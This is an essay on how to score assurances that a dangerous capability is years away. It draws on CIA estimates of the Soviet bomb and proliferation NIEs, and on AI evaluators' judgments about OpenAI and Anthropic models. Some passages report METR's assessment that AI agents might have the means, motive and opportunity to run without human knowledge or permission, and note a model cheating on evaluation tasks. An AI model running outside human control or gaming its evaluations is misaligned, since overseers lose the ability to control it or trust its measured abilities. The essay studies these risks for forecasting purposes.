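# The track record of assurances that a dangerous capability is still years away

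## What a time-bounded assurance says and how it is scored

A time-bounded assurance is a statement that a named actor will not, or probably will not, reach a named capability within a stated period. American intelligence agencies have issued such statements since the 1940s, first about the Soviet atomic bomb and later about missiles and other countries' nuclear programmes. AI companies and the organisations that test their models now issue them about AI that could automate AI research, escape human control or carry out cyberattacks. In both fields people use these assurances to judge how long they have to prepare, so an error can leave them unprotected or lead them to spend heavily on guarding against a danger that does not come.

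Two examples, 77 years apart, show what such a statement contains. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, dated 6 July 1948, its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest date by which it was "remotely possible" for the Soviet Union to have completed its first atomic bomb, and that mid-1953 was the most probable date. On 19 November 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its evaluation of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR judged that, if trends held, the systems OpenAI developed over the following six months were unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or to be able to keep themselves running independently of humans.

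The threshold of an assurance is the level of capability whose arrival would make it false. Its window runs from the date of issue to the end date. The table lists these and the other parts of both statements.

| Part | CIA, July 1948 | METR, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The Soviet Union | OpenAI |
| Threshold | A first completed atomic bomb | AI that makes AI researchers over ten times as fast, or AI that can acquire and defend the resources to run without humans |
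| Window | To mid-1950 or mid-1953, depending on which date the reader takes | Six months |
| Probability | "Remotely possible" by mid-1950; no figure | "Unlikely" for each threshold; no figure |
| Conditions | None stated | No algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power |
| Evidence | Uranium geology, field reports, and the American, British and Canadian experience | Tests on software tasks, the model's written reasoning, and statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify |
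| Decision | None named | None named |

Small differences in these parts matter a lot. METR's conclusion covered only OpenAI, so a breakthrough at Google in January 2026 would not have made it false. The CIA's threshold was easy to check because a nuclear explosion throws radioactive debris into the air. An American weather plane picked some up within days of the Soviet test, as the historian William Burr (2009) recounts. No instrument can detect a tenfold speed-up in research, so a company might pass that point, or believe it had, months before outsiders agreed.

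The empty last row matters too, because the same probability can be reassuring for one decision and alarming for another. In the simplest model, a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss L is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds C/L. A 5% risk therefore doesn't justify a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, but it easily justifies one that costs a hundredth. The CIA sent its memorandum to the President, the armed services, the State Department and a congressional committee, which had different precautions to consider. METR came closer to naming a use. It explained that both of the dangers it considered could arise before a company releases a model, so its assurance bears on whether to continue development.

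US intelligence agencies often issue their assurances in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal judgment on which they agree. Iran Watch's *National Intelligence Estimate, Iran* (2007) describes NIEs as the agencies' most authoritative written judgments. AI companies also publish assurances. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issued its first Risk Report under its current safety policy in February 2026 and planned a new one every three to six months. Outside evaluators such as METR issue assurances too. They take no payment from the companies for this work, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but they depend on the companies for access, and OpenAI's lawyers had to approve a November 2025 text. Among government bodies, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) that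 fully automated advanced cyberattacks were "unlikely to 2027", and warned that technical surprise was likely.

### Statements that resemble an assurance

Much of what evaluators publish concerns the present. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put models' success rate on hour-long software tasks above 40%, up from less than 5% in late 2023. This is a measurement and does not predict next year's rate. In June 2026, METR (2026) wrote that it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, would enable fully automated AI research. This judgment was hard to make even though the model was finished. METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered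 none of its figures robust, and relied on other test results and the long-term trend.

A statement about the present becomes an unintended assurance when readers supply their own end date. Anthropic invited this in its February 2026 report by calling the risk from automated research low "for the time being". The claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised at length. The crucial question was whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based this on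 other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

Confusion also arises over which of an estimate's dates to score. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. That October, Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had erred by only a few months, counting from the earliest possible date in its estimate, mid-1950. The committee's chairman, Senator McMahon, then read out the most probable date, mid-1953, which made the error almost four years. Burr prints both versions, and both men quoted the estimate correctly. The earliest possible date is the start of the range that the estimator takes seriously, while the most probable date is the peak of the probability within that range. Well over half of the probability can lie after the peak, so arrival by the most probable date need not be more likely than not.

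The CIA had come closer to a usable assurance in December 1947, when its analysts called a Soviet bomb doubtful before 1953 and almost certainly impossible before 1951, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). Both judgments were wrong, but they left less to argue about afterwards because each gave a date and a degree of confidence.

A conditional estimate counts time from an event instead of a date. "Within five years of a decision" is the usual form for nuclear weapons, and outsiders may not learn of the decision until long after it. If the decision never comes, the estimate's deadline never arrives. The 2007 NIE on Iran, which appears in World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran’s Nuclear Weapons*, mixed several of these forms in a few lines. The agencies described how Iran could first make enough material for a weapon "if it decides to do so". They gave late 2009 as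 the earliest possible date for enough highly enriched uranium, called that date very unlikely, and thought 2010 to 2015 probable. The State Department's intelligence bureau added its own assurance that Iran was unlikely to reach that point before 2013.

### Ability and intention

Whether an actor can do something is a separate question from whether it wants to, as US intelligence estimates on Iran show. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (2008) reports that in 2005 US agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, but only moderate confidence that it was unlikely to have one before the early to middle 2010s. Two years later, the CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* stated, again with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003.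 The judgment of Iran's intentions had largely reversed, while the dates for its ability had hardly moved, although the 2007 dates were for uranium and the 2005 dates were for a finished weapon.

While it holds, an assurance about ability is more reliable than one about intent, because factories and uranium take years to assemble, while a government can change its mind in a week. METR's assurance of November 2025 was about ability. METR argued only that OpenAI's systems would lack the necessary skill, and did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match those of its developers. By the following spring that argument had weakened. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside the leading companies had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents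 plausibly had all three for a small operation but lacked the means to make it robust against countermeasures, and it expected that limitation to weaken substantially within months. Once an evaluator can no longer argue that a system lacks the ability, it has to rely on evidence about motive and safeguards, which it has less experience measuring.

### Two kinds of error

A missed arrival occurs when the capability arrives inside the window that an assurance covers. The Soviet bomb is the standard example. In a false alarm, the opposite error, someone predicts that a capability will arrive within a certain period and it does not. From the mid-1990s, US agencies estimated that Iran would be capable of producing a nuclear weapon within five to ten years, and the National Intelligence Estimates of 2001 and 2005 repeated the same interval. One observer quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists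 called this a "rolling estimate". Iran built no weapon in any of those periods, but the agencies had estimated only when it would be capable of producing one, and a defender could argue that it came close to that. When the threshold is loosely defined, both false alarms and assurances are harder to refute.

Forecasters can give a correct assurance about a weapon and later raise a false alarm about the same one. *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), a secret CIA essay by Abbot Smith, an official who helped produce the estimates, lists intelligence agencies' forecasts about major Soviet weapons. In 1957 the agencies said the Soviet Union could not have a defence against ballistic missiles by 1962, and they were right. In 1959 they expected the first working system between 1963 and 1966, but the one around Moscow did not begin operating until 1968.

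A fair score has to count both missed arrivals and false alarms, because an estimator can avoid the first by always answering "soon" and the second by always answering "not yet."

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the usual measure in 1950. For a yes-or-no event it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Someone who puts the risk of arrival at 5% scores 0.0025 if nothing happens and 0.9025 if the capability arrives. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

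Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If the true probability is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Averaged over many forecasts, the score therefore rewards calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 5% chance, about one in twenty of them happen.

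The CIA attached no probability to its earliest date, but the exact number makes little difference, because any probability of 10% or less for a bomb before mid-1950 scores at least 0.81. Hillenkoetter's "few months" don't improve the score, since the formula takes no account of near misses.

With only a handful of forecasts, luck outweighs these differences. An evaluator who correctly puts the risk of each of ten independent assurances at 5% still has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one failure. If the true risk is 15%, three times what the evaluator believes, there is still a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) that all ten hold. Ten successes in a row are only about three times as likely if the risk is 5% as they are if it is 15%.

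Suppose one forecaster puts the chance that a capability will arrive in each window at 5%, and another puts it at 15%. Each time the capability doesn't arrive, the first forecaster scores better by 0.02. When it does arrive, the first scores worse by 0.18, which cancels the lead from nine windows without an arrival. Before the first arrival, the scores therefore can't distinguish overconfidence from skill. To show from its record alone, with 95% confidence, that its risk per window is below 5%, an evaluator would need 59 correct assurances in a row, which would take almost thirty years with consecutive six-month windows.

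Even that figure assumes the cases are independent, and real assurances seldom are. Steury reports that the CIA repeated its mid-1953 date until five days before the Soviet test. Those repetitions count as one mistake, or not much more. Correct assurances should be discounted in the same way, since a series of METR assurances that all assume a trend will continue will be right or wrong together.

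### Why the record resists scoring

Smith had once tried to calculate how often the NIEs were right and found it impossible. The agencies had produced some 1,200 to 1,500 since 1950, and he guessed that these contained at least 25,000 judgments. Most were probably right, but Smith saw no cause for pride in that because most were too easy. The same objection applies to counting successful assurances. A forecaster deserves little credit for predicting that a country without a reactor will not test a plutonium bomb this year, so a score is meaningful only when compared with that of a simple method, such as extending the existing trend.

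Other judgments could not be checked, such as when analysts wrote that a foreign leader was in serious trouble. Some could be scored as either right or wrong. In March 1953 the agencies said a Soviet thermonuclear test was possible by mid-1955. The test took place on 12 August 1953, and six days later, before they had confirmed it, the agencies issued an NIE saying that a test might come at any time. Smith conceded that this record could be seen as good or bad. His larger boast, that no important Soviet weapon had appeared in fifteen or twenty years without advance notice in an NIE, has the same weakness, because estimators can predict a weapon and still be years wrong about its date.

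Smith also asked how to score an estimate that an event is "probable", which he took to mean about 60%, when the event doesn't happen. Brier's formula gives a score of 0.36, compared with 0.16 if the event happens. The formula doesn't resolve his harder case, in which the United States acts on the estimate and prevents the event, so a warning that worked looks like a false alarm.

An estimate's tone can also influence readers more than its wording. In September 1962 the agencies discussed at length whether the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba. They never wrote that it probably would not, but readers came away with that message, and Smith accepted that this reading was not altogether wrong.

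METR's condition, "if trends hold", shows most clearly why conditional assurances are hard to score. If a breakthrough had carried OpenAI past the threshold in February 2026, the condition would have failed and the assurance would have been void on METR's own terms, but a government that had postponed its precautions would still have been unprotected. It would be unfair to call this a plain error, because METR stated the condition openly and stressed that it could not rule out such a break. But leaving it out of the record would hide the risk that readers bore. A scorer should therefore record it twice, as void for the conditional claim and as a missed arrival for anyone who relied on the six months alone.

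## How often nuclear estimates were right

Smith gave up on scoring the thousands of judgments in the NIEs, but one group of them is easier to check. From 1957 the US agencies regularly estimated which other countries would try to build nuclear weapons. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Nicholas Miller, 2022) compared the estimates issued up to 1966 with what those countries went on to do. Close to 80% of the assessments Miller could test were correct, and accuracy rose from 39% in 1957 to 92% in 1960.

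### Miller's 199 assessments

Each assessment in Miller's study is a judgment about one country's intentions, or occasionally about a group of countries. He counted it as correct if the agencies gave an event better than even odds and it happened in time, or gave it worse than even odds and it didn't. If they named no period, he allowed ten years, the standard window for these NIEs. He set aside 54 judgments as too vague to test, which left 199. Deciding whether a country was pursuing a bomb is the most debatable step, so Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* repeats the analysis with another scholar's list of nuclear programmes. The share of correct assessments fell slightly, to 75%.

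| Year of estimate | Assessments tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 18 | 38.9% |
| 1958 | 25 | 56.0% |
| 1960 | 36 | 91.7% |
| 1961 | 32 | 81.3% |
| 1963 | 27 | 85.2% |
| 1964 and 1966 | 61 | about 87% |

Miller also gave the agencies' phrases numerical values, so Brier scores can be calculated. The score for 1957–58 is about 0.38, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The score for 1960–66 is about 0.12. Misplaced certainty accounts for half of the 1957–58 score. The agencies treated 14 events as certain in that period, and only six happened. In 1960–66, 29 of the 31 events they treated as certain happened.

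Miller's figures can also be used to test Smith's suspicion that most correct estimates were too easy, at least for the countries that the agencies had identified as intelligence targets in 1958. Lower scores are better. Someone who knew only how often the assessed events came true, and gave that frequency as the probability every time, would have scored 0.243 in the first period and 0.230 in the second. The agencies did far worse than this in the first period, scoring 0.520, but far better in the second, scoring 0.065.

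Miller thinks the analysts improved because they learned from their early failures. In October 1958 the US Intelligence Board, which approved the NIEs, circulated a post-mortem on that year's estimate. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), a collection of declassified documents, shows that the Board found its sources on French plans inadequate and wanted more reporting from embassies. Controlling for other characteristics of the countries, Miller found that accuracy on the 1958 targets rose by about 70 percentage points. Accuracy on other countries rose by about 14 points, which could be chance.

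He also tested several rival explanations:

- Presidents Kennedy and Johnson cared more about the spread of nuclear weapons than Eisenhower had, but accuracy had already jumped by September 1960, before Kennedy's election.
- The treaties that discouraged new programmes came later still, in 1963 and 1968.
- Eight of the 13 members who had served in 1957 on the board supervising the estimates were still there in 1958, and the same number in 1960, so new staff can't explain the rise between those two years.
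- America's first spy satellites, the Corona series, began flying in 1959. They mostly photographed programmes in Asia and Israel, while the estimates improved for Japan and for allies in Europe.
- The agencies did not become vaguer over time, so they weren't protecting their score by avoiding clear predictions.

This is a good case against the rival explanations, but "learning from failure" needs some qualification. A ten-year forecast made in 1957 ran until 1967, so analysts could not have seen it fail by 1960. By then, they could have learned more about each country's politics. In their later estimates of West Germany, they discussed its voters, its doubts about American protection and the likely Soviet reaction. Miller judges that reasoning mostly sound, although the analysts put too much weight on treaties. The improvement also reflects fewer independent changes of mind than 199 assessments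 might suggest. West Germany and Japan account for 40 of the assessments, and once the agencies had decided that neither country was likely to build a bomb, they could repeat a correct answer in each new estimate.

### The assurances on their own

The 80% figure includes correct predictions that a country would pursue nuclear weapons, but someone deciding whether to rely on an assurance needs to know how often predictions of restraint were right. Seven of 11 were right in 1957–58, and 92 of 105 were right in 1960–66. Overall, 17 of 116 were wrong, or about one in seven. Even in 1960–66, the more accurate period, about one in eight was wrong.

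Even the strongest assurances were sometimes wrong. Miller coded 36 assessments as giving an event no chance, and three of those events happened. The agencies did better when they were less absolute. In 1960–66, their wording implied a 20% chance for each of 25 events, and four of them (16%) happened.

In October 1964, US intelligence agencies wrote that Israeli leaders had "probably" not yet decided whether to build a bomb. The National Security Archive's *New Release Reports Country-by-Country Nuclear Capabilities* (2012) calls this judgment a mistake. Six weeks later, the CIA told a presidential panel that Israel had probably decided against building one. According to the historian Avner Cohen, whom the Archive cites, Israel had an operational weapon by May 1967.

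Whether a one-in-seven failure rate is tolerable depends on how much a precaution costs relative to the loss it prevents. Under the C/L rule, a precaution that costs a tenth of that loss would still be worth taking after such an assurance, but one that costs a fifth would not.

The rate may be too low or too high as a guide to other assurances. Some of the assessments were very easy, such as the twelve on Albania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Romania, which were Soviet allies with little prospect of an independent bomb. The agencies got all twelve right. On the other hand, a government's intentions are hard to predict over ten years, and an equally good analyst should be wrong less often over six months.

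Miller found that assessments with a window shorter than ten years were about 34 percentage points less likely to be correct, other things being equal. This figure combines predictions of arrival, which are less likely to come true in a shorter window, with assurances, which are more likely to hold, so it doesn't show that short assurances are riskier. He left out the NIEs of 1982 and 1985 because they had switched to a standard window of five years, which would have made the comparison unfair. An estimate from 1974, which still used ten years, scored 89%.

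Some assurances rest on doubts about a country's ability to build a bomb. Burr (2013), in *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates*, describes a report that Libya was "highly unlikely" to achieve a nuclear weapons capability within ten years. The analysts cited poor leadership and a lack of coherent planning, and Libya never built a bomb. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 17 serious nuclear weapons projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and they took about 17 years. Like the Libya analysts, Hymans points to poor leadership. He blames political leaders who interfered with their scientists. Whatever the cause, analysts who gave assurances after 1970 were working in a period when most new projects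 failed.

### Why other researchers get different answers

The political scientist Alex Bollfrass reports an even better record than Miller does. In an article for the political science website Good Authority, he compares how well American, British, and East and West German intelligence tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. The American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while the German agencies' estimates were wrong half the time. When agencies made mistakes, they usually underestimated a country's progress. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates.

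The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined US intelligence on 16 of the 25 states that scholars believe tried to develop nuclear weapons. In their conference paper *Misunderestimation* (2006), which led to a journal article in 2014, they found by contrast that the United States overestimated these states' programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. They attribute this mainly to the influence of policy, and partly to the agencies' culture and organisation.

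Much of the disagreement comes from which countries the researchers include. Miller's sample has many that never sought a bomb, and these are easy to assess correctly. Montgomery and Mount studied only states believed to have tried, which required the harder judgement of how far and how fast a real programme had progressed.

The findings depend as much on the question asked as on the sample. Miller asked what governments intended, while Bollfrass and two co-authors asked about the progress of programmes. An agency can be right that a country wants a bomb and wrong by years about when it will have one. It can also make opposite errors about the same programme, missing a hidden facility while expecting known ones to work faster than they do. Miller's sample also includes the poor estimates of 1957–58, whose errors were mostly false alarms, while Bollfrass's ten-to-one ratio is based on estimates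 from the 1960s onward.

In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, the agencies put the chances at better than even that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within the next few years. A National Security Archive page is headed *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*, but in earlier commentary the Archive pointed out that India took almost ten years to decide to produce and test a device. The agencies were right that India would go nuclear but expected the decision too early, so the forecast can be counted as either a success or a false alarm.

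Bollfrass's figure of over 90% and Miller's one failure in seven could both be true, though Bollfrass's sounds more reassuring. Suppose that agencies get 8% of their estimates wrong, and that ten out of every eleven errors are underestimates. Just over 7% of all estimates are then falsely reassuring. If half of all estimates are reassuring, about one in seven of those fails. Bollfrass doesn't report how many estimates were reassuring, so this is only an illustration. But overall accuracy makes assurances look more reliable than they are whenever underestimates make up a larger share of the errors (here 91%) than reassuring estimates make up of all estimates (here 50%).

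Miller's figures are the most useful for judging how far to trust an assurance, because only they separate predictions of restraint from predictions of pursuit. But they cover one decade and mostly concern intentions. Bollfrass's work covers progress over a longer period and suggests that the errors after 1960 were mainly of the dangerous kind.

### Famous failures and forgotten ones

Most people judge the record by its disasters. Bollfrass argues that scholars, journalists and politicians draw conclusions from unrepresentative cases such as Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Legislatures hold inquiries into failures but not into correct estimates, so a collection of inquiries can help explain why estimates go wrong but can't show how often they do. The case of the Soviet bomb has the same limitation.

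Selective memory also hides some errors. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that experts remember the countries that surprised them by getting nuclear weapons and forget the many that surprised them by not doing so. He thinks the word "proliferation", which biologists use for the multiplication of cells, encourages people to expect steady growth. Forecasters have persistently overestimated how many countries would get nuclear weapons and how soon. After South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its arsenal, US intelligence remained suspicious long after international inspections had ended.

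These biases have opposite effects on how accurate the agencies appear. Studying famous failures exaggerates how often agencies miss a weapon, while neglecting cases of restraint hides how often they predict one that never comes. Researchers have to look for false alarms deliberately to judge the record fairly, since false alarms seldom produce a memorable event.

### The false alarms

In 1957–58, 18 of the 32 predictions of proliferation in Miller's sample were wrong, compared with eight of 51 in the following period. The agencies wrongly concluded at least twice each that Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany had nuclear ambitions.

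The general forecast in June 1957 was better than its reputation. The agencies thought it nearly certain that "an increasing number of countries" would obtain nuclear weapons over the next decade. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and Israel had a weapon just before the ten years were up. The forecast was correct, but it was so vague that it would have been hard to get wrong. The agencies also gave Japan an "even" chance of building a bomb, which the National Security Archive describes as wrongheaded in retrospect. Brier's formula penalizes that error much less than false certainty.

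A false alarm can still do harm if the measures taken in response create new dangers. West Germany may never have wanted a bomb enough to build one, but American officials hoped to keep it from doing so by promising it access to US weapons in a war. By 1960 the agencies were warning that it was "not without risk" to station nuclear weapons abroad and train local forces to use them. Around the same time, a congressional committee worried that a coup in a NATO country might lead to the seizure of American weapons.

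Kennedy's 1963 warning is the best-known alarm of the period, and people often quote it without its condition. Asked about the stalled talks on a nuclear test ban, Kennedy (1963, *The President's News Conference*) feared that by 1970, "unless we are successful, there may be 10 nuclear powers instead ...", and that by 1975 there might be 15 or 20. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975 if India's 1974 test counts.

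Whether Kennedy's forecast was a false alarm depends on what he meant by "successful". The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed a partial test ban a few months later, which arguably counted as success and meant the forecast no longer applied. But the ban allowed underground tests, and the agencies wrote in 1964 that it posed no significant technical problem for a small weapons programme, so it probably wasn't what kept the number of nuclear powers down. Kennedy also said "may" without giving a probability, so his statement can't be scored and works better as an argument for a treaty than as an estimate.

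Three months later, the US Intelligence Board's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) gave almost the opposite message. It predicted no widespread proliferation over the next ten years, even though more countries would become able to build a bomb. Only China and Israel had joined the nuclear-armed states by June 1973, so the less dramatic of the US government's two forecasts that year was right.

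Warnings about Iran have gone on for much longer. Opinio Juris' *Iran Will Have the Bomb Soon! Really, This Time We Mean It!* (2012) recounts that in 1984 *Jane's Defence Weekly* quoted West German intelligence sources who thought Iran's production of a bomb was entering its final stages. Senator Alan Cranston estimated that Iran was seven years from a bomb. The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* lists many more warnings. In 1992 a House Republican task force was 98% certain that Iran already had all or virtually all the components for two or three working nuclear weapons. In 1995 Benjamin Netanyahu, then an Israeli member of parliament, said Iran would be able to produce a nuclear weapon in three to five years, and senior American and Israeli officials said it was about five years from a bomb.

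Treating these forecasts as a single forecaster's record would be unfair, because they came from politicians, anonymous officials and journalists, who don't have to agree their wording with a dozen other agencies. The Monitor's list also includes an assurance that proved right. In 1997 the Monitor reported that experts thought Iran unlikely to acquire nuclear weapons for eight or ten years. The dates also need checking, since Opinio Juris puts Netanyahu's forecast in 1992, an error that the Monitor has since corrected.

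Repeating an estimate of "five years" isn't necessarily a mistake. If a country has a one-in-five chance of getting the bomb each year, the expected wait remains five years however long it has already lasted. But at those odds, only about one country in 800 (0.8³⁰) would go thirty years without a bomb, as Iran did from 1995 to 2025. Either the annual chance was much lower than the forecasters believed, or something kept reducing it.

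Overestimation also occurs outside nuclear questions. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, examined more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials and found that the officials were overconfident and too ready to think statements were true (false positives). This fits the estimates of 1957–58 better than it fits Bollfrass's ten-to-one ratio, and is a reason not to assume that security professionals always err towards complacency.

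### When someone prevents the outcome

Some alarms failed because people acted on them. The Monitor's 1997 report attributed the longer timetable for an Iranian bomb to American pressure on Iran's nuclear suppliers. Around 2010, saboteurs used the computer worm Stuxnet to damage centrifuges at Natanz. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war. A destroyed enrichment plant can't produce material for a bomb, though an undeclared or uninspected facility still could.

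Part of the difficulty is that forecasters often leave out whether they have allowed for such action. If q is the probability that a capability will arrive when nobody interferes, and s is the probability that someone stops it, the overall probability of arrival is

p = q(1 − s)

Suppose a nuclear programme has an 80% chance of succeeding if nobody intervenes, and there is a 50% chance that nobody will. The overall probability of success is then 40%. If someone stops the programme, a forecaster who said 80% has a squared error of 0.64 and one who said 40% has a squared error of 0.16, though both may have understood the programme equally well. A forecaster should therefore give both numbers. The overall probability can always be scored because it already allows for prevention, while the conditional one can be scored only when nobody intervened.

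However, leaving out the cases in which governments intervened makes the alarms look less accurate than they were. Governments tend to act against the programmes that look most advanced, so the omitted alarms are the ones that were most likely to come true.

Forecasters whose predictions failed cannot always claim that they would have been right without outside intervention. Hymans warns that a counterfactual quickly loses plausibility if it requires more than a "minimal rewrite" of what happened. He applies this to Iraq, arguing that mismanagement had ruined its nuclear project before the 1991 Gulf War, which many observers believed had stopped the project within months of success. He also thought in 2013 that Iran's slow progress fitted the wider pattern of badly run programmes. If he was right, outside pressure was only partly responsible for the delay.

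Some of these claims can be judged from dates alone. The 2025 bombing can't explain why a 1995 forecast for the years up to 2000 failed. Pressure on suppliers in the 1990s might, if there is evidence that it delayed work that was otherwise on schedule. In that case, it is fairest to score the forecast twice, as with METR's condition. It is void as a forecast of what Iran would have done without interference, and a false alarm as a forecast of what would happen.

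Assurances need the same treatment. Someone who predicted in 2024 that Iran would have no bomb by the end of 2026 may turn out to be right, but the attacks would be part of the reason. Counting the prediction as a success without noting this would make the next assurance look more reliable than it is.

An intervention can also make the next forecast harder. In August 2026, during a second campaign of strikes, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that Iran might still hold enough highly enriched uranium, if processed further, for up to ten bombs. US agencies believe that Iran's new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is more interested in a weapon than his father was, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. Iran has not let international inspectors back into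 the sites bombed in 2025, or into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared that year, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Bollfrass found that intelligence tended to be more accurate where inspections were stricter, so the attacks may have delayed an Iranian bomb but also made any new assurance about it less reliable.

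## Judging others by one's own path

When a country keeps inspectors out, analysts still have to give dates, and they often fill the gaps with how their own country did it. This is a form of mirror-imaging, the assumption that another actor will reason, choose or build as the estimator would. Borrowing the missing facts from their own history leads analysts to a narrower range of dates than they could give by admitting they know nothing about a rival's reactors, and that range looks as if it rests on evidence. One way to detect mirror-imaging is to ask whether the estimate would change if the estimator's own history had been different.

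Mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival behaves as one would oneself, can cause false alarms as well as failures to foresee a capability. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues describe how American officials noticed that physicists in Nazi Germany could publish on subjects that the United States censored. The officials concluded that the Germans were pretending to be lax about secrecy to hide a bomb programme. But German work was still at the basic research stage in spring 1945.

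### Groves's 20 years

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, gave three estimates in late 1945 of how long the Soviet Union would take to build one. According to the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves said 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace in September and 5 to 20 years in October. In November he said 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter", if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy.

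Groves had asked the companies that built his plants. Vince Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, found records of what they told him and other officials in May and June 1945. A DuPont manager thought the Soviets would not live long enough to copy the company's plutonium works at Hanford. Other executives gave figures:

| Company | Type of plant | Time the Soviets would need |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Plutonium production | At least four or five years, with the basic plans |
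| Westinghouse | Electromagnetic separation of uranium | At least three years, with captured German specialists |
| Union Carbide | Gaseous diffusion of uranium | At least ten years, without American knowledge |

The United States had pursued all three methods at once because nobody knew which would work, but the Soviet Union needed only one. The Soviets tested their first bomb four years and three months after the June meeting, using plutonium, the same material that Hanford produced. DuPont's president had therefore come fairly close, although his figure covered only the plant. Groves based his estimate on the whole American effort. In 1948 he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not build a bomb within a decade even with complete blueprints, citing the 12,000 drawings for the gaseous diffusion plant, none of which a plutonium bomb required.

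Houghton rightly calls this a classic case of mirror-imaging. The list of things Groves thought the Soviets had to copy would have been much shorter if the Americans had built one kind of plant instead of three.

Gordin points out that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew, as most outsiders did not, that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. The physicists, many of whom had met their Soviet colleagues before the war, were less dismissive. Leo Szilard said six years in 1945, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said five years in 1946. Both estimates pointed to 1951, which was still two years after the first Soviet test.

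The physicists were not simply better judges than Groves, though. According to Gordin, the obstacles Groves named, such as scarce uranium and ruined industry, were the ones that slowed the Soviets most. But Groves left out Stalin's willingness to put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population and to seize factories from Central and Eastern Europe.

### The CIA's arithmetic

The CIA's nuclear analysts were mostly physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. In October 1946 the agency expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. It called ten-year estimates of this kind "educated guesswork" and listed "our own past experience" among their sources. Over the next two years the analysts increasingly favoured 1953. Steury writes that this made their projections more precise but less accurate.

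In a report of 1 June 1947, the analysts said they believed the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor, the stage the United States had reached in December 1942. The Americans had then needed 31 months to reach their first test, in July 1945. The analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and called the result, January 1950, "the absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

Steury thinks American experience did not offer a valid timeline, but it was a better guide than he allows. The first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946. Adding the time the Americans took to get from first reactor to first test gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the real Soviet test. The match was partly luck, since uranium shortages slowed the Soviet project while stolen designs sped it up. The analysts' main errors were to count from a date five months too late, treat the result as the earliest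 possible date rather than a likely one, and then add more than three years to get their most probable date.

The analysts added those years mainly because of uranium. The West had nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while some Soviet ore contained only 1–2%. The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys and did not know that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals. In March 1948 they also assumed that Western export controls were working and that a shortage of equipment was holding back Soviet plants.

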